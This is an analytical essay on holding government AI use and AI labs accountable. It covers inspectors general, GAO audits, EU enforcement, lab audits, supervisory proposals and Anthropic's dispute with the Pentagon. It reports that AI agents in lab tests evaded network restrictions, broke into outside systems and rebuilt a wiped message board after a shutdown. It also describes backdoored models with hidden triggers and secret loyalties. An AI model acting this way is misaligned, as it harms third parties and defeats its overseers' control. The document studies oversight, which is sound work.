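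On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those at the Defense Department and VA. He gave Congress neither notice nor detailed reasons. The dismissals had no known connection with AI, but they affected offices that audit it. Ten weeks earlier, the Defense Department's inspector general had published a review of the chief AI office's governance of AI (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's*, 2024). GAO later audited the same office.

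Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In O'Donnell's terms, the court found an encroachment but did not reverse it. The notice rule gives Congress time to object, but it does not require the president to keep an inspector general if Congress does.

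Congress can now do little to strengthen inspectors general's protection against dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to forbid presidents to dismiss the heads of certain expert agencies without good cause. The court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Caputo interprets the new ruling as an attempt to make government easier to understand, because voters know whom to blame if the president is responsible for everything. That approach relies on vertical accountability, and O'Donnell doubted that voters could hold governments to account alone. The ruling does not itself abolish the notice rule for inspectors general, whom presidents could always dismiss without cause. But courts would probably strike down a law that allowed their dismissal only for misconduct.

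GAO is safer because its head answers to Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Congress therefore cannot make GAO both independent of the president and able to enforce its own findings against a department.

Dismissing an inspector general does not necessarily silence the office. VA's inspectors published both of their criticisms of the chat tools in the year after the president removed their chief. But readers cannot tell from published reports which subjects an inspector general with little job security chooses to avoid.

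### What AI adds to the auditor's task

An auditor who suspects that a ministry paid for a road without a tender can look for the tender documents. To find out why an AI system gave a certain answer, an auditor may need the agency to have kept the version of the model that was running that day, the prompt, the output, and a record of what the official did with it. VA lacked the necessary records because nothing in a medical record showed that a chat tool had written part of it.

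Suppliers also hold some of the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that in GAO's Pentagon survey, an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the department using a model cannot examine it, an auditor who relies on the department's files will learn little about it. Agencies should secure access before they sign the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies, whose reported use of AI has more than doubled in a year, to collect and apply the lessons of earlier AI purchases.

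Auditors must also know which systems exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) counted 126 active uses in the IRS's inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were either research and development efforts or too sensitive to report publicly. Journalists and taxpayers' groups could not raise the alarm about those 65 because, unlike GAO, they could not see them. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. In an earlier government-wide review, GAO told fifteen agencies to correct or complete their inventories.

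Auditing AI takes people who understand the systems. The documented shortages are mostly in the audited agencies, but they hamper auditors too, because agencies short of specialists will struggle to produce the test results auditors want. The IRS unit that produces the agency's AI inventory lost 63 staff in 2025, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026). VA's National AI Institute, which helps lead the department's work on AI in health care, had three employees.

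AI may save auditors some reading, but it cannot supply missing logs. VA's inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools they were investigating, to go through interview transcripts and documents, and then checked its output against the originals.

### Should courts defer only to audited AI?

Caputo proposes to give agencies a stronger reason to keep such evidence. American courts have often deferred to agencies on technical questions because judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. Under his "deference to audit", an agency that used AI in a decision would earn deference by showing that it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The proposal would also define when a change to a model counts as a change to the rule it applies and therefore requires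 a new public procedure.

The proposal would let a court attach consequences to a bad or missing audit, support that GAO and the inspectors general lack. The IRS managers might have made documentation a priority if the agency stood to lose cases without it. Caputo also argues that one audit of a system could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This is important for agencies with few specialists.

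But the agency would do the auditing, and the court would verify that it had done so. Many agencies probably could not audit well at present, since most posts in the Pentagon's division were empty and the IRS had no testing documents for most of the uses that TIGTA examined. If courts applied the standard strictly, they would often withhold deference, which might push agencies to improve or might deter them from using AI that works. Lenient courts would reward agencies for the self-assessment that Irrgang criticised. Inspectors general or GAO could check a sample of the audits, but they would need more technical staff, and the inspectors general would still work for a president who can dismiss them.

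Lawsuits would also check only some uses of AI. A taxpayer can challenge a penalty, but a patient may never learn that a chat tool wrote a misleading sentence in their medical notes.

Peterson raises a problem that would remain even if every agency had enough auditors. His mathematical model divides official acts into clearly lawful, clearly unlawful and contested ones. To use AI on a large scale, an agency must turn vague legal limits into stable pass-or-fail tests. These tests expose blatant violations, but a later government that wants to abuse its power inherits them and can keep adjusting a contested act until it passes. In the model, once the tests deter blatant violations, making them more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger.

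Peterson has no data on how often this happens, and he does not recommend giving up audits. But his argument is a reason not to let a passed audit settle a case. A judge who defers to the audit on whether the system works should still decide independently whether the government used it for a lawful purpose.

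## Can the same idea govern AI developers and new AI oversight bodies?

O'Donnell's definition does not cover an AI developer, because a company is not a state agency. If a developer breaks a safety law, that is an ordinary matter for a regulator. But if the regulator knows about the violation and does nothing, that omission may be unlawful, and a court that acts against the regulator exercises horizontal accountability.

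AI oversight involves four relations, and O'Donnell's conditions fit some better than others. The AI proposals below draw mostly on banking and corporate audit, not on O'Donnell, but his conditions are still a useful test of the proposals.

| Who checks whom | Example | Which of O'Donnell's conditions carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency checks another state agency (horizontal accountability) | A court annuls a ministry's illegal decree | All of them |
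| A state agency checks a company (regulation) | The European Commission questions OpenAI | Legal authority, will, capacity, autonomy and a presumed breach of law; only the target differs |
| An outside auditor checks a company | The yearly audits that Illinois will require | Will, capacity and autonomy; legal authority only if a statute grants it |
| An office inside a company checks its managers | An internal audit team | Will, capacity and autonomy from the managers; its authority comes from the board, and it looks for poor risk management, whether or not anyone broke a law |

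### The European Commission and the escaped agents

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission can investigate suspected breaches and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, according to an August article in The Next Web.

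In July, just before these powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July. They broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

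In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

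The Commission has considerable autonomy, since neither company funds it or chooses its staff. Its legal authority is less certain, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, a lab could do much of its riskiest work, on unreleased models, without answering to the Commission. An auditor faces the same difficulty when an inquiry has to stop at an exempt state company.

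The Commission also depends heavily on what the companies tell it. OpenAI's own engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, so the Commission could hardly have understood it sooner.

### Auditors from outside the company

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. The Great American AI Act also contains an audit scheme, but it is still a draft and gives auditors no legal right to enter a lab.

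An audit required by law is a firmer basis for oversight than a voluntary one, which a company can stop commissioning after a bad result. But an auditor can only report its findings. If they show a breach of law, a state regulator, prosecutor or court has to act on them, just as O'Donnell's audit offices need courts.

Money can compromise an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and that both firms collapsed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people after the regulator let Boeing carry out checks on its own plane.

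Auditors' access to the model is just as important. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only if they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that access. An annual audit with such limited access could easily pass a model with a serious hidden flaw.

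### Internal audit at the labs

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes an internal check on companies that aim to build AI able to match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Their boards are responsible for overseeing risk, but many directors work part-time and rely on what senior managers tell them. A head of research whose career would benefit from releasing a model may play down its dangers.

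Schuett's remedy is a permanent team that reports directly to the board and assesses how well the company manages risk. Senior managers would not be allowed to interfere with its work. The chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell it how much to trust that estimate. The team could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

This team resembles one of O'Donnell's mandated agencies, and the board, which can replace the chief executive, resembles the court or legislature that acts on the agency's findings. But the directors may want the new model released as much as the managers do, and then the team has nobody else to appeal to.

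In 2023, Schuett saw no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team, although most public companies have one and EU law requires banks to have one. In a survey of 51 experts, 86 per cent agreed that such labs should have one. Schuett conceded that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits, and that they depend on auditors being able and willing to find weaknesses, the same two qualities O'Donnell asked for in a state overseer.

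The labs' most prominent promises since then have been to give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. These evaluators would see far more than an ordinary outside auditor, but access alone does not give them the power to stop anything a lab does.

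### A supervisor who can stop a training run

Amodei cited bank supervision as his model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that these evaluators, who have a desk in the building and a right to publish, lack three things that make bank supervision work. First, a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. Second, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. Third, as a last step, the supervisor can act directly, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

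They propose to put a supervisory team inside each lab and pay it from a fund to which all participating labs contribute. A new independent body would run the fund. The team would take a concern to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. A person who does not report to the chief executive would hold the power to stop three kinds of action:

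- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs only to publish certain facts, including who holds each power and who can override it. Contracts would come next, then legislation. They point out that American bank supervision also began by agreement, when the New York clearing house examined its members and expelled those that failed, long before a statute required this.

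This is a serious attempt to supply the autonomy and authority that embedded evaluators lack, but it would still fall short of regulation. A contract binds only the labs that sign it, and a lab facing the loss of years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. If the lab ignored the stop, the supervisor would probably have to sue, and the training run might finish before a court ruled. The shared fund prevents one lab from punishing its supervisor, but the labs could still cut the budget together.

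They acknowledge other weaknesses in the proposal. The supervisor would depend on the lab for information, and many people with the right skills have worked for a lab or hope to. A lab that accepted a binding stop alone would fall behind its rivals, so they suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of labs have signed. The proposal also does not suit models whose weights are public, because there is no single company in which to place a supervisor.

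Even a secure supervisor may hesitate to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A stop order is also useless if the lab cannot carry it out. When OpenAI wiped the message board its escaped agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

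Three of the four co-authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. Their comparison with banking supports the design, but nobody has yet tried the design at an AI lab.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

A private supervisor would do little to stop a government that wants to misuse a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal deals with this danger and is the closest of these ideas to O'Donnell's horizontal accountability.

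The foundation worries about hidden objectives in the models that officials use. A model might have a general political bias, or a backdoor, which is a hidden instruction that takes effect only under a certain condition. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and simple attempts to remove the trigger failed. A model might also have a secret loyalty and favour one person or organisation whenever it can. Such a model could overlook intelligence that incriminates that person or organisation, or slightly favour one policy in thousands of memos.

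The executive branch has good reason to check AI models for loyalty to a foreign power or to the company that built them, but no such reason to check them for loyalty to the executive itself. Yet the foundation finds that every institution now in a position to evaluate these models is part of the executive branch, and that their evaluations are classified.

The executive also has great influence over the labs. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department licenses exports of the chips they need, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security authorisations determine which products agencies may buy. A president might not have to ask for a favour, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its wishes. The foundation gives no instance of an administration seeking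 a secret loyalty. The precedent it cites is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two courts found this pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

The foundation therefore wants Congress to create its own evaluator, within GAO or as a new body with similar protection. A statute would authorise it to test the models the government uses, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation thinks labs might welcome this, since a lab under pressure to plant a backdoor could truthfully say that the evaluator would find it.

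That reply would be true only if the evaluator were very capable. It would need staff who can search a model for hidden goals, and labs compete for the same people. A right to test models would not be enough, so Congress would also have to write access to the weights and training data into the statute. Labs would then have reason to fear leaks of their most valuable property.

Classified uses are even harder to oversee. Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for national security users, has different safeguards from the commercial one, so finding the commercial version safe would not show that the military's version was safe too. The evaluator would need staff with security clearances and access to systems that the executive branch controls. If the Pentagon refused, Congress would have to try to force access through the budget or the courts.

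The evaluator might also serve a party. If the president's party controls Congress, its leaders may not want an embarrassing test, while a hostile majority may want one for partisan reasons. The foundation itself warns that the access needed to verify a model can also be used to shape its behaviour, and Congress could use it that way too. The long single term of GAO's head offers some protection, and giving opposition parties the role O'Donnell suggested would also help.

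These are good reasons to design the body carefully, but they don't make the executive a suitable judge of its own models. GAO already audits the Pentagon, so it seems a better starting point than a new agency. GAO's tests of the models, like its other work, could lead only to recommendations, which Congress or a court would have to act on.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether courts will check an executive branch that pressures a developer. O'Donnell's concept applies in its strict sense because the courts were judging the acts of the president and the defence secretary, even though a company brought the complaint.

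Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude but contractually barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then applied the label under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

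The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. In a memorandum, the Pentagon cited the company's ability to alter the model and an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government, arguing that a supplier should not hold a "private veto" over lawful military operations. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote switch, that Claude was not reliable enough for the two uses, and that the government was punishing it for its public views.

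In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what the statute allowed. Officials had prepared their justification one business day after Hegseth ordered the result. The day after the label became final, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic they were "very close" to a new contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

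The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling in detail. The majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. They considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since put its case to Hegseth and lost.

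Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is the most worrying consequence of the ruling, because every developer trains new versions of its models, and on the majority's reading a secretary could probably apply the label to any developer.

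The Washington ruling does not by itself show that horizontal accountability failed. O'Donnell wanted courts able and willing to rule against the executive, but he did not expect them to do so every time, and the majority did examine Anthropic's claims. However, the majority's broad reading of the statute leaves later judges much less to enforce. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute in her case, so both rulings can stand. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott, while the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

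On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

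Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts while it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. A smaller developer might have given in. If a developer quietly accepted an unlawful demand, judges would have no case to decide, and probably only an evaluator with access to the developer's models could discover what it had agreed to.
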